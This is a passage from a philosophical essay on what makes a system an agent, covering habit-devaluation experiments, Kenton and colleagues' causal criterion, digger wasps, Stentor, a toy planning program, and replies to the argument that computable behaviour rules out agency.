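| Pressing a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days |

None of the five gave good evidence that longer training produces stronger habits. In the shock experiment, a white rectangle on one side of the screen warned of a shock to that wrist, and the participant could cancel the shock by pressing a foot pedal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74 percent on average, while responses to the other warning fell by 2 percent. The group trained for 33 trials did not differ reliably from the group trained for two.

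In the noise experiment, devaluation changed responses differently in people who had 48 trials per signal than in people who had four. This hints at an effect of training, but people with 96 trials did not differ from those with four, which is hard to explain if repetition caused the difference. In the coin experiment and the New York snack experiment, the data were about four times more probable if extra training did not change the effect of devaluation than if it did. This is moderate evidence against an effect of training, rather than just a failure to find one.

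Later studies also failed to reproduce the original result. Pool and colleagues repeated the experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues repeated it in a brain scanner, as in the original. In both studies more training made no difference, but most participants in every group kept pressing for the snack they had supposedly had enough of. Both teams concluded that one day of training on the task is enough to create a habit.

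Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew nobody would make them eat it straight away, so they may have been saving it for later. Others may have stopped eating early for fear of seeming greedy, or pressed because they were bored. To avoid these problems, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. After devaluation, one of the two outcomes meant losing money, while the other still meant winning it. They analysed the results of 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three.

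Again training made no difference, but most participants now behaved in a goal-directed way. Those who had misunderstood the instructions about the loss were more likely to keep pressing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two snack studies and found that continued pressing there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked. The reanalysis was unplanned and correlational, but it suggests that instant habits are the less likely explanation.

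People do have habits, and some experiments reveal them by allowing very little time to respond. The same people can follow their current goals when they have longer to prepare. Changing the relation between action and outcome has not proved a better way to find habits under ordinary conditions (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

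A clear drop in responding after devaluation is good evidence that the expected outcome controls the response. Continued responding is much weaker evidence of a habit, because the animal or person may still want the outcome, may not have noticed the change, or may want something else that responding provides.

### The causal criterion of *Discovering Agents*

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does given the information it has.

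Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p it reaches the square it aimed for, and otherwise it slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is

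p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The difference between the two chances is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so going right is the better choice if p and q are both above one half or both below it. Kenton and colleagues start with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, which gives the mouse a 70 percent chance of getting the cheese if it sets off to the right and 30 percent if it sets off to the left. These chances swap if the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1, or if the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25. A mouse that knows about either change and wants the cheese should set off to the left. If both changes happen, it should go right again.

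The mouse must be able to discover the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, out of sight, even a clever mouse will go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish an intervention in a single trial from a lasting change in the rules. Only the lasting change tests whether the mouse's policy adapts, because the mouse can discover it over repeated trials.

The experimenter finds out what the mouse cares about by cutting causal links. Suppose the mouse's chance of cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If it then ignores changes in the ice, it had cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter can also stop the mouse's choice from affecting its position. If the mouse had been adjusting its choice to get the cheese, it should now stop responding to changes in the cheese's location. A variable counts as a decision if its rule responds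 to changes in something further down the causal chain, but stops responding once the variable can no longer affect what follows.

This criterion has an advantage over Orseau and colleagues' comparison of descriptions. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does what a device for blocking the pipe would do, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider, so by this criterion it is not an agent. The criterion also works for a single choice between left and right, where the mechanical description is so short that an agent description can hardly be shorter.

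Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies all the decisions and goals correctly if five assumptions hold. One is that agents always choose the best available policy, although real mice do not. Another is that only decisions respond to downstream changes in the way just described. The theorem shows that the experiments will find agents of a certain ideal kind if nothing else in the situation behaves like them. It cannot show that everything that passes is an agent, because it assumes that there are no false positives. The result can also depend on which variables the experimenter includes.

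### The thermostat with and without its designer

Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a machine that cools the room when it is switched on. In a cold room, the thermostat switches the machine on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the machine on. It never corrects the mistake because nothing in it compares its actions with their effects. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' criterion.

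Kenton and colleagues reach a different conclusion if the system includes the thermostat's designers. If the designers had known that the machine cools the room, they would probably have built a thermostat that switches it on when the room is too warm. Together, the thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapt and count as an agent. For programs that learn by trial and error, Kenton and colleagues likewise consider the training process an agent, but generally not the finished program if its policy no longer changes.

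They consider it an important insight that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This agrees with Fulda's view that a thermostat's goals belong to its designer. But including the designer in the system makes the criterion very easy to meet. If doors had been heavier, someone would have designed a heavier doorstop, so a doorstop and its designer also form an agent. The designer does the adapting, and would count as an agent without the doorstop.

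The bacterium's case is similar. It passes the test that Fulda's account suggests, because it drifts the other way when someone moves the sugar. But moving the sugar changes only what the cell senses, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test requires changing what its actions do. For example, an *E. coli* could have flagella that push it forward when they turn clockwise and make it tumble when they turn counterclockwise, the reverse of the usual arrangement. If its signalling stayed the same, it would tumble when the sugar concentration was rising and run when it was falling, so it would drift away from the sugar. The usual models of its signalling include no mechanism that would correct this.

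Over many generations, natural selection could favour descendants whose signalling suited the reversed flagella. The lineage would then adapt, but the individual cell would not, just as the designer adapts rather than the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues count the swimming cell as an agent, so they must accept that an agent can fail to notice when its actions stop working. That seems defensible for very simple organisms, but the two definitions then disagree about the standard example of minimal agency.

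### The digger wasp

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original reports on the digger wasp and found that they do not support the story philosophers and cognitive scientists often cite. In that story, the wasp inspects her burrow again every time someone moves her prey, which is taken to show that she only seems to be an agent. Douglas Hofstadter named such behaviour "sphexish" after the wasp genus *Sphex*, and Dennett used the story for decades.

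The French naturalist Henri Fabre first described the repetition in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and each time she brought it back to the entrance and went down alone. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Fabre treated the second colony as an exception. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related species, and their wasp dragged in her grasshopper after four to seven repetitions.

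A 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells reports Fabre's forty trials and, in the same paragraph, the Peckhams' contrary finding. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold only Fabre's trials in 1963. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge, and many others relied on them.

Later studies found that the number of repetitions varied a great deal. Baerends, working with a different kind of digger wasp in the 1930s and 1940s, got up to twenty before the wasp dragged in her caterpillar. In 1959 Teschner got no more than three or four from another species. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and took the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

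Repeating the visit can also be useful. Some wasps go into the burrow alone to turn round, so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position probably helped keep it from getting stuck in the entrance. The repetition looks stupid partly because observers assumed that the visit was only an inspection.

Moving the prey changes what happens when the wasp leaves it at the entrance, so a wasp that stops leaving it there may have adjusted to the consequences. But the tendency to go in alone might also weaken with repetition, whatever happens to the prey. To test between these explanations, an experimenter could tie a thread to the prey and pull it away from some wasps only when they left it, and from others also when they tried to drag it in. If the wasps adjust to consequences, the first group should change its routine sooner. None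 of the experiments that Keijzer describes made this comparison.

Baerends's wasps looked after several burrows at once and visited each one before bringing more food. By changing the number of caterpillars in an artificial nest, he showed that what a wasp found on this visit determined how much she brought later, even the next day. This result, which the usual story leaves out, shows memory and goal-directed behaviour in the thin sense. It does not show that the wasp knows what the caterpillars are for, because a device that counted them and fetched what was missing would behave the same way.

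### *Stentor*

The single-celled *Stentor* is between half a millimetre and a millimetre long. *Switching of behavioral modes and their modulation by a geometrical cue* reports that it attaches to underwater surfaces and eats bacteria, smaller ciliates and debris. In the early twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Jennings described how it responds to repeated irritation. It first bends away, then reverses the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, then contracts, and finally lets go and swims off.

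The order makes sense if the cell tries less disruptive responses first. Bending is a small disruption, while swimming away means giving up a feeding place. The review *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that more recent experiments and mathematical modelling have demonstrated sequential logic in these reactions. *Stentor* can also learn to ignore a harmless mechanical disturbance.

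Neither finding shows that the cell takes account of whether its responses work. A device that counted irritations could bend after the first few, contract after several more, and then let go. Because the sequence would stop whenever the irritation stopped, an observer might well think the device had kept trying until something worked. Learning to ignore a disturbance also requires no knowledge of consequences, only that the disturbance recur.

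An experimenter could test this with pairs of cells. The first cell's bending would switch off a stream of irritating particles. The second would receive the same stream for the same length of time, but its bending would have no effect. A cell that only counted stimuli would respond to both streams in the same way. If the cells learn from the results of their actions, the first should rely more on bending in later trials, and the second should move on to other responses sooner.

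### A planning program that passes the tests

A thermostat needs only one extra rule to cope with the reversed heater. If the room has been getting colder for ten minutes while the heater is on, the thermostat swaps its two outputs. The thermostat now changes its policy in response to this one change in the effect of its actions, but hardly anyone would say that the rule had turned it into an agent.

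A slightly longer program can adjust to both devaluation and changes in what its actions do. Suppose it controls a lever and stores the results of its last ten presses and last ten waits. It values a pellet at 1 and nothing at 0, averages these values for each action, and subtracts 0.1 from the average for pressing to account for effort. If nine of its last ten presses produced a pellet and waiting produced none, pressing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and waiting is worth 0, so it presses.

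If an experimenter changes the value of a pellet to −1, pressing becomes worth −1, and the program stops before making another press. It therefore responds to devaluation without any new experience of the lever. If the experimenter instead leaves the value at 1 but delivers pellets only when the program waits, it stops pressing after at most ten presses without food, then waits and collects the pellets. The program meets the requirements of the devaluation test, the belief criterion, and Kenton and colleagues' definition.

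One response is to accept that the program is an agent. Kenton and colleagues could consistently do so, because they say their definition is weaker than accounts of goal-directedness that require self-awareness, planning and flexibility. On this view, agency is common and fairly easy to build, and people who find it absurd to call the program an agent are probably thinking of consciousness or moral responsibility.

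One could instead say that the program lacks something the rat has, most obviously a stake in the outcome. The rat turned against the pellets because they seemed to make it ill, while the program's preference changed because someone edited a number. Nothing happens to the program if it never gets another pellet, so for Barandiaran and colleagues it has no norms of its own. Putting the program in a robot that has to find its own fuel could answer part of this objection, but the robot would still not make and repair its own parts.

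Following rules does not rule the program out as an agent. The experiments that show the rat's pressing is goal-directed do not show that anything other than rules produces it, and Block objected to stored replies, not general methods. If the program is not an agent, the reason must be something other than how it chooses.

Failing the tests does not rule out agency either. An overtrained rat fails the devaluation test, and someone who drives to her old office on the first day of a new job fails a similar test, but most people would still say that she drove there. Desmond might not count the rat's inherited reactions as actions, since he denies that an organism acts when selection has fixed its response in advance. But the driver acquired the habit herself, by doing something she once had good reason to do.

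These tests therefore detect one kind of control, in which a system chooses actions because of the results it expects and how much it values them. Passing the tests is enough to count as an agent for someone who thinks agency is only this kind of control, but anyone who also requires self-maintenance or a stake in the outcome needs other evidence.

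## Deciding whether computable behaviour rules out agency

The planning program that presses a lever for pellets follows rules throughout. Some people think this alone shows that it never decides anything. If they are right, a rat never decides anything either, provided that rules of some kind also describe everything that happens inside it. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands develop this reasoning into an argument about organisms in general.

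### The argument from computability

Set out as numbered premises, with one that they leave mostly implicit, the argument is:

1. An organism that responds consistently to its surroundings must have mechanisms that produce its responses.
2. Computable functions can describe every such mechanism.
3. If computable functions describe every step from one state of the organism to the next, there is no gap in the chain where the organism could decide what happens.
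4. A system is an agent only if it decides what happens in such a gap.
5. Therefore, if computable functions describe everything that produces an organism's behaviour, the organism is not an agent.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands argue that an organism needs mechanisms to respond consistently, because without mechanisms it would change at random and presumably soon fall apart. They add that a system in exactly the same state and surroundings will always change in the same way.

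They defend the claim about the gap with a dilemma. An agent that changes its surroundings has to do so by changing itself, so it would have to decide its own next state. To do that, it would need either to be free of causes for a moment or to contain a second system that decides. The second system would then need a third inside it, and so on without end.

The argument depends on a distinction between goal-directed behaviour and agency. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands find goal-directed behaviour in some chemical droplets, in robots and in complex animals, and they think mechanisms can explain all of it. They reserve "agency" for a system's capacity to determine its own course, at least to some extent, and hold that this requires a mind. On this usage, a bacterium swimming toward sugar shows goal-directed behaviour but may or may not be an agent. They accept Barandiaran and colleagues' condition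 of interactional asymmetry as sound, but see no way for a system without a mind to meet it.

To them, people's experience of deciding seems undeniable, so they suggest that some living things may exploit a physical process that is not computable, rather than concluding that nothing is an agent. The effect would have to be small, because a large disruption would destroy the regular mechanisms that keep the organism alive. They call this proposal "a theoretical conjecture and not a metaphysical postulate". The argument can fail even if the conjecture is true, and only the argument bears on whether computable behaviour rules out agency.

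### Automatic machines and choice machines

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands illustrate the missing gap with a distinction that Turing (1936) drew between two kinds of machine in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. In an automatic machine, now called a Turing machine, the internal state and the scanned symbol completely determine the next move. In a choice machine, the state and symbol sometimes allow several moves, and the machine must wait for an external operator to make an arbitrary choice.

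Turing mentioned choice machines as a way of dealing with axiomatic systems. Suppose a machine is deriving consequences from the statement "A and B". The rules of logic allow it to write down either A or B next but don't determine which, so the operator has to pick.

According to Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, a cell that continually produces its own parts is an organic version of an automatic machine. The cell's parts constrain one another so thoroughly that each state leads to the next. They conclude that what makes organisms orderly also prevents them from being agents, at least in the intuitive sense.

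A choice machine's state does not determine all of its steps, but that does not make it an agent, because an external operator chooses the remaining steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* allows the operator to be a device, so a coin-tossing gadget could fill the role. We could count the operator as part of the system, but then we would have to ask how she chooses. If her state determines her choice, the larger system is automatic, and if it does not, we face the same question about what makes her choice.

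Even with gaps, then, a system decides only if something about the system itself determines the outcome. The regress that Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands use against computable agents is therefore also a problem for their alternative. If a non-computable event in a nerve cell determines which option an animal takes, one can still ask whether the animal decided that event or it merely happened inside the animal.

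### What the claim about mechanisms excludes

Organisms need some consistency to survive, but much less than responding the same way every time. Suppose a bacterium has a 10 percent chance of tumbling in each tenth of a second while the sugar concentration rises, and a 30 percent chance otherwise. Its runs toward the sugar will last a second on average, and its other runs about a third of a second. Two cells in the same state may still do different things next. The bacterium reliably reaches the sugar because its probabilities are stable, so consistent behaviour does not show that the same state always leads to the same next state.

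Consistency does not imply that computable functions can describe every mechanism, since the halting function h is consistent but not computable. But computable functions can describe the behaviour of any organism with a limited life if only finitely many differences in its surroundings affect it and any probabilities are rounded. Its behaviour then fits in a finite table, which is always computable.

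This makes the claim easy to defend, but it also means the claim excludes almost nothing. Suppose a person has as much freedom as the most demanding philosopher could require, and makes fifty yes-or-no decisions a day for eighty years. Her decisions form a finite string of 1,460,000 bits. A program that contains the string can print it, so the string is computable. This takes nothing away from her freedom, since someone could write the program after her death.

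The argument would threaten her freedom only if earlier conditions fixed each decision before she made it. A computable function could match her decisions even if that were not so. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands themselves treat computability as a claim about what people can model, so computability alone does not mean that an organism's causes fully determine its behaviour.

They also describe machines whose mechanisms may not be computable. Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design robot controllers directly on a chip, selecting the properties of each transistor and the connections between them. The controllers guided robots by sight, but they worked much less well on another chip, or on another part of the same chip, because they depended on electrical peculiarities of the spot where they evolved. Simplified circuits and programs based on a detailed analysis failed to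 reproduce their behaviour.

This is good evidence that a mechanism can depend on physical details that a simple model leaves out, but weak evidence against computability, since a more detailed simulation might succeed where the simple ones failed. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands say only that it is difficult to imagine how anyone could show these dynamics to be computable. Whether or not they are computable, hardly anyone would call the circuits agents because their electrical behaviour is hard to simulate.

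### Computable and deterministic are different properties

A system is deterministic if its present state and its inputs leave only one possible next state. It is computable if a step-by-step procedure can work out what it will do or, for a system that involves chance, how likely each outcome is. A system can have either property without the other.

| | Computable | Not computable |
|---|---|---|
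| Deterministic | A thermostat: its state and the temperature fix its response, and a short table gives it | An imaginary device that displays h(1), h(2), h(3) and so on: every digit is fixed, but no procedure gives them all |
| Involving chance | A fair coin: the probability of heads is one half, but nothing fixes the next toss | An imaginary coin whose probability of heads is a number that no procedure can generate |

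Numbers of the kind needed for the last coin do exist. Turing gave an example that has an exact definition but is not computable. Roughly, its nth binary digit is 1 if the nth computing machine prints digits forever, and 0 otherwise. A coin could in principle have this number as its probability of heads, but nobody could find this out by tossing it. After a million tosses, an estimate of the probability would still typically be off by up to about 0.0005, and infinitely many computable numbers lie within that range.

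Whether there is a gap depends on determinism, not computability, as the examples show. The device that displays the values of h is not computable, but each digit is fixed before it appears, so the device has no more room to decide than the thermostat has. The next toss of a fair coin is open, although its probability is easy to compute. The support that Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands offer confirms that the gap depends on determinism, because the claim that identical states always have identical successors is a statement of determinism.

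They may mean the coin's actual results rather than its probabilities, since they give randomness as a classic example of non-computable behaviour. If a fair coin were tossed forever, the list of results would almost certainly be incomputable. But every finite part of that list is computable, and organisms live for only a finite time.

Their conjecture is therefore about the wrong property. An organism could contain a non-computable process and still be fully deterministic, in which case it would have no gap. A process that involved chance would provide a gap whether or not it was computable. According to the biologist Robert Rosen and recent work on "relevance realization", organisms are incomputable. Even if that is true, it would not by itself make room for agency.

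Explaining free will by chance also has problems. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, recounts that the physicist Arthur Eddington announced in 1928 that quantum theory had removed science's objection to free will. Another physicist, Arthur Compton, then proposed that the brain might contain an amplifier that turned tiny quantum fluctuations into decisions. Both later backed away from these views, as it became clear that randomness was not what people meant by freedom. Lloyd observes that people usually toss a coin when they can't decide, and the result then replaces a decision of their own.

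### Steward on settling what happens

If the real worry is about determinism, its best-known recent defender is Helen Steward, who argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that agency itself, and not just moral responsibility, is incompatible with determinism. On her view, to act is to settle, at the time, something that was not settled before. When a dog gets up and goes to the door, it could have stayed where it was, and its getting up settles which of the two happens. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before the dog was born had already settled this, so the dog had nothing left to settle.

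Steward takes it as clear that people and many other animals, including dogs, act, and she infers that determinism is false. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands similarly reason from the experience of agency to a non-computable process, but Steward identifies the relevant property correctly. Her argument does not depend on morality or on consciousness of one's reasons, so it applies to animals as well as people.

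The drawback, as with Potter and Mitchell's condition of indeterminacy, is that physics could refute the ordinary belief that dogs act. If physicists showed that the world is deterministic, most people would sooner believe that their own idea of what acting requires was mistaken than that no dog has ever gone to a door.

Defenders of the opposite view can question what "settling" means. Suppose two deterministic chess programs reach a position from which White will win in four moves. The position and the programs already determine the result, yet White wins only because it plays those four moves. The game is already settled in the sense that no other result is possible, but the last move settles it in the sense of bringing the result about. Steward needs the first sense, because she holds that an action must decide between possibilities that are still open. The second is enough for someone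 who thinks an action only has to bring about its result.

Steward also has to explain why an undetermined action is not just a chance event. She replies that the power to act or refrain belongs to the whole animal, and that no random event inside it settles what it does. This distinguishes her view from Compton's amplifier, but it is hard to see what could show that an animal has such a power. Suppose an animal flees from a certain noise 70 percent of the time, and a machine with a random number generator does the same. The records of their behaviour would look alike, and a short program could compute the probabilities for both.

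### List on alternatives at the level of the agent

In a 2014 article and his book *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), the philosopher Christian List accepts that an agent with free will must be able to do otherwise, but denies that determinism in physics rules this out. Descriptions of agents use concepts such as hunger, intention and choice, and a single state in such a description can correspond to many physical states. Physics can therefore be deterministic while the description of the agent is not.

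Suppose, for example, that a fox is hungry and close to a hen house, and that exactly two physical states, A and B, fit this description. The laws of physics take A to a state in which the fox goes in, and B to a state in which it waits. Each physical state has only one successor, but the state "hungry and close to a hen house" has two, so going in and waiting are both possible at the level of the fox.

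If List is right, physics can be fully computable and deterministic and still leave the organism alternatives. The fox in the example has two options, even though the example's rules fit in a table with two rows.

One objection is that the fox is in fact in either A or B, so only one option is really available, and the second appears only because the description leaves out some details. List answers that being able to do something belongs to the level of description that includes agents and actions. Physics describes particles and their motions, and it has no concept of a fox's options. He compares this with other sciences, whose laws and probabilities people do not dismiss just because a more detailed description exists.

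How good this answer is depends on what one wants alternatives for. It explains why a farmer can sensibly say that the fox might have waited. It will not satisfy Steward, who thinks that what the fox does must still be open in the world as a whole when it acts, because physics had already determined what the fox would do.

Alternatives in List's sense are also very common. Any ordinary description of a spinning coin leaves open whether it will land heads or tails, even if the coin is deterministic. List therefore does not treat alternatives as sufficient for free will. He also requires that the system be an intentional agent and that its intentions control what it does. These two requirements exclude the coin, and any further dispute about bacteria and thermostats would have to focus on these requirements too.

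List's argument also does not cover every system that seems to choose. Any reasonable description of the planning program as an agent includes its values and its record of recent presses, which together determine what it does next. The program therefore has no alternatives at the level of agency either. If it decides to press, then deciding does not require alternatives of this kind.

### A decision as one of the computed steps

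A third reply to the argument is that a decision needs no gap in the chain of states, because the decision is itself one of the steps. The planning program works out that pressing is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0, compares the two numbers and presses. If it decides at all, it does so by making this comparison. The comparison is part of the uninterrupted chain, and the outcome depends on it, since the program would have waited if the values had been reversed.

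A system can move to its next state by comparing options, without containing a smaller system that chooses how to compare them, so there is no regress. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands assume instead that a system which decides its own next state must either escape its causes or contain a further decider. They ask how a mind could disrupt the sequence of causes, but a mind that decides by comparing options doesn't have to disrupt it.

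They consider a more elaborate version, in which a brain models several possible futures and evaluates them. They answer that this machinery is still computable and can be represented as operations on symbols, which are by definition "devoid of mind". But a description can leave something out without showing that it is absent. A list of the positions of 32 pieces of wood on a chessboard doesn't mention check, yet one of the kings may be in check. If they mean instead that no process that can be described this way can amount to a mind, they are assuming what the argument was supposed to prove.

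A similar point applies to their distinction between goal-directed behaviour and agency. They can define agency as requiring a mind that mechanisms cannot explain, but then a fully mechanistic organism is excluded only by definition. Barandiaran and colleagues, who count a swimming bacterium as an agent, use the word in a different sense, so the computability of the bacterium's behaviour is no objection to their view.

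Anyone who holds that decisions are computed steps must also say which computed steps count as deciding. A thermostat with a single threshold compares two numbers, but few people would say that it decides to turn on the heating. Perhaps the steps that count are those that compare the expected results of different actions. One might also require that the system have a stake in the results. The reply to the argument from computability therefore succeeds, but it does not show that any particular computable system is an agent.

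The remaining disagreement is whether deciding requires more than one open outcome. Steward thinks it does, and that physics must leave those outcomes open. Potter and Mitchell also require indeterminacy, but they separate agency from free will. Loosely speaking, an agent does what it wants, and a being with free will can also reason about what to want. So someone could think that free will requires more than one open outcome and still accept that a deterministic bacterium acts.

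### Dennett's Martians

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands find their problem in the work of the philosopher Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking around inside would see only parts pushing against one another and nothing that explained a perception. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett examined a more extreme case, which he credited to Robert Nozick. Suppose some Martians are so intelligent that they can predict human behaviour from physics alone, as engineers can predict a thermostat, and never need to think of people as having beliefs or goals. Beliefs and goals might then seem to be only a convenience for less intelligent observers.

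Dennett argued that the Martians would be missing something real. His example is a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, including those of a different broker with a different voice, would have had the same effect on the market because they would also have been orders for 500 shares. Martians who did not notice this could predict each case separately without understanding why the differences between them did not matter.

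He also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. They watch a woman answer the telephone. Her husband tells her that he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing after calculating the motions of an enormous number of particles. If the Martian knew nothing of beliefs and intentions, it would see the human's success with so little information as magic.

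In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett suggested a general test: a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them bit by bit. For example, a strip of 1,000 cells might alternate between black and white except for ten errors. Listing every cell takes 1,000 bits. Giving the rule "alternate" and the positions of the errors takes far fewer, since 10 bits are enough to locate each error. By this test, the pattern is real even though it is imperfect, and even if nobody has noticed it.

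The Martian example fully satisfies the premise of the argument from computability, because the Martians know a procedure that gives every movement a person will make. If Dennett is right, the person's beliefs and goals are nevertheless real patterns in those movements, so a complete physical prediction does not show that there is no agent.

One objection is that the particles seem to cause everything that happens. Potter and Mitchell quote Jaegwon Kim, who asked why the basic conditions underneath a higher-level property could not replace it as the cause of its supposed effects. The stockbroker example suggests an answer. If the stockbroker's fingers had moved slightly differently, the market would have reacted in the same way, but if he had ordered 5,000 shares, it might not have. The order explains the market's reaction better than the exact movements do. Kim could still reply that the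 order can be a good explanation without being a separate cause.

A more serious problem for Dennett is that his test admits too much. Hurricanes, tides and thermostats all allow short descriptions, so being a real pattern cannot be enough for agency. The pattern has to be one of goals and suitable actions, and even then a shorter mechanical rule may replace it. Block's lookup robot is another difficult case. It too would telephone orders for shares and bring home bottles of wine, so the intentional pattern would be as real in its behaviour as in a person's. If the robot is not an agent, finding the pattern is not enough to establish agency.

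### Unpredictable decisions

The Martians can foresee what people will do, but people often cannot foresee it themselves. Lloyd argues that this inability follows from the theory of computation. He calls anything that makes yes-or-no decisions a "decider" and represents it by a Turing machine. A dog that decides whether to fight or flee counts as a decider, because Lloyd assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the physical process behind the decision.

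No general method can determine, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will answer yes, answer no or never answer. Such a method could also be used to determine whether any Turing machine eventually stops, which is impossible. Lloyd notes that the result holds whether the decider is deterministic or includes a "guessing module" that makes random choices.

A dog does not have unlimited time, however, so Lloyd considers deciders with a deadline and counts silence as "no". Their decisions are computable, because one can run the decider until the deadline and see what it decides. But he proves that no general method can always give the decision within the same deadline.

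The proof numbers all the deciders that meet the deadline, and all the problems. If a general method could always predict these deciders' decisions in time, one could build a new decider that takes problem k, predicts decider k's answer, and gives the opposite answer. The new decider would also meet the deadline, so it would already have a number on the list, say 57. On problem 57, it would then have to give the opposite of its own answer. This is impossible, so the general method cannot exist.

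The theorem shows only that a method that works for every decider must sometimes be slower than the decider. Lloyd goes further in his summary, writing that nobody can know in general what a decider will decide without a process at least as involved as the decision itself. This is too strong if it is meant to cover each individual decision. Anyone who has read a program that counts to a million and then answers "yes" can predict its answer in far fewer than a million steps. Lloyd gives a similar example from his own life. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

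The theorem also concerns the number of steps, not the time they take, so a faster computer could go through all the steps of someone's decision and announce the result before she had made it. Lloyd considers this possibility and says it would be demoralising. A decider may therefore be unable to foresee her own decision even when someone else can easily foresee it.

Lloyd uses these results to explain why people feel free. He proposes a test in which deciders ask themselves four questions: whether they make decisions, whether a computer could simulate how they make them, whether they can model their own behaviour and that of others, and whether they can predict their own decisions. Anyone who honestly answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe she has free will. A thermostat fails the test because it cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system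 may meet the criteria, though he does not take this to imply that it is conscious.

The test is about the belief in free will, which is all that unpredictability can support. A coin is unpredictable without being an agent, and a mother who knows in the morning that she will fetch her child from school at three still acts when she goes. A bacterium's inability to foresee its next tumble doesn't show whether it acts, because it has no expectations about itself at all. Lloyd also leaves the matter open. He says that compatibilists, who think free will is compatible with determinism, can regard his results as justifying a central feature of free will, while their opponents can regard them as explaining an illusion.

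### Being the source of a decision

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram had earlier offered a related explanation of why the will appears free. Many systems can be predicted without simulating every detail, as when an astronomer uses Kepler's laws to predict a planet's orbit without tracking every molecule in the planet. Wolfram suspected that human behaviour can be predicted only by simulating every detail. Selmer Bringsjord objected that this explanation, even if correct, does not show that the will is free.

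Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, accept this objection and try to explain what would make a computed decision the agent's own. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who knows how to make thousands of breakfasts. On some mornings he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. They also suppose that physics is deterministic and computable. One night, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail, put the data and a powerful computer into a safe, and let the computer calculate what he will make.

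Whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast, the data in the safe were enough to produce the answer without John's thoughts that morning. If this casts doubt on his freedom, it does so in both cases, so the speed of the prediction cannot matter. Krumm and Müller think the important question is whether the computer had to go through something corresponding to John's thoughts about his wife. If it got the answer by unrelated means, John has reason to worry that his thoughts were not the source of his decision. But if every successful prediction has to include those thoughts, one can identify John with them, and the computer contained a second representation of John.

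They turn this into a conjecture about universal Turing machines, which can reproduce the results of any other Turing machine. Let T be a machine, x its input and p_T a description of T. A universal machine U satisfies

U(p_T, x) = T(x)

for every T and every x on which T stops. The conjecture is that, for most machines T, U can get the right result only by some form of step-by-step simulation of T. The universal machines in standard textbooks do work this way. Krumm and Müller have not managed to prove that all of them must, and they are still looking for the right way to make the conjecture precise.

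Even a proof would not settle John's case. Someone could build a universal machine with a special table for John, listing his breakfast for each of finitely many starting conditions, and have it simulate every other machine step by step. It would then predict his omelette without containing anything that corresponds to his thoughts. Krumm and Müller allow for this when they say that many universal machines may have to simulate a particular machine step by step, but perhaps not all. It also seems wrong that John's authorship of his breakfast should depend on whether such a table could exist, because what matters is how he arrived at the omelette, which the table does not affect.

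Krumm and Müller expect to find this kind of sourcehood in a large variety of computational processes, so it would not be unique to agents either. If there is no shortcut to predicting a storm, the storm is the source of its rain in the same sense. Their account therefore helps answer the complaint that the laws of nature, not John, made the decision, but only because John's thoughts and feelings are already good candidates for being part of him. A bacterium's signalling may or may not amount to caring about sugar, so one would first have to settle what in the cell the agent could be.

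## Checking claims that organisms are not computable

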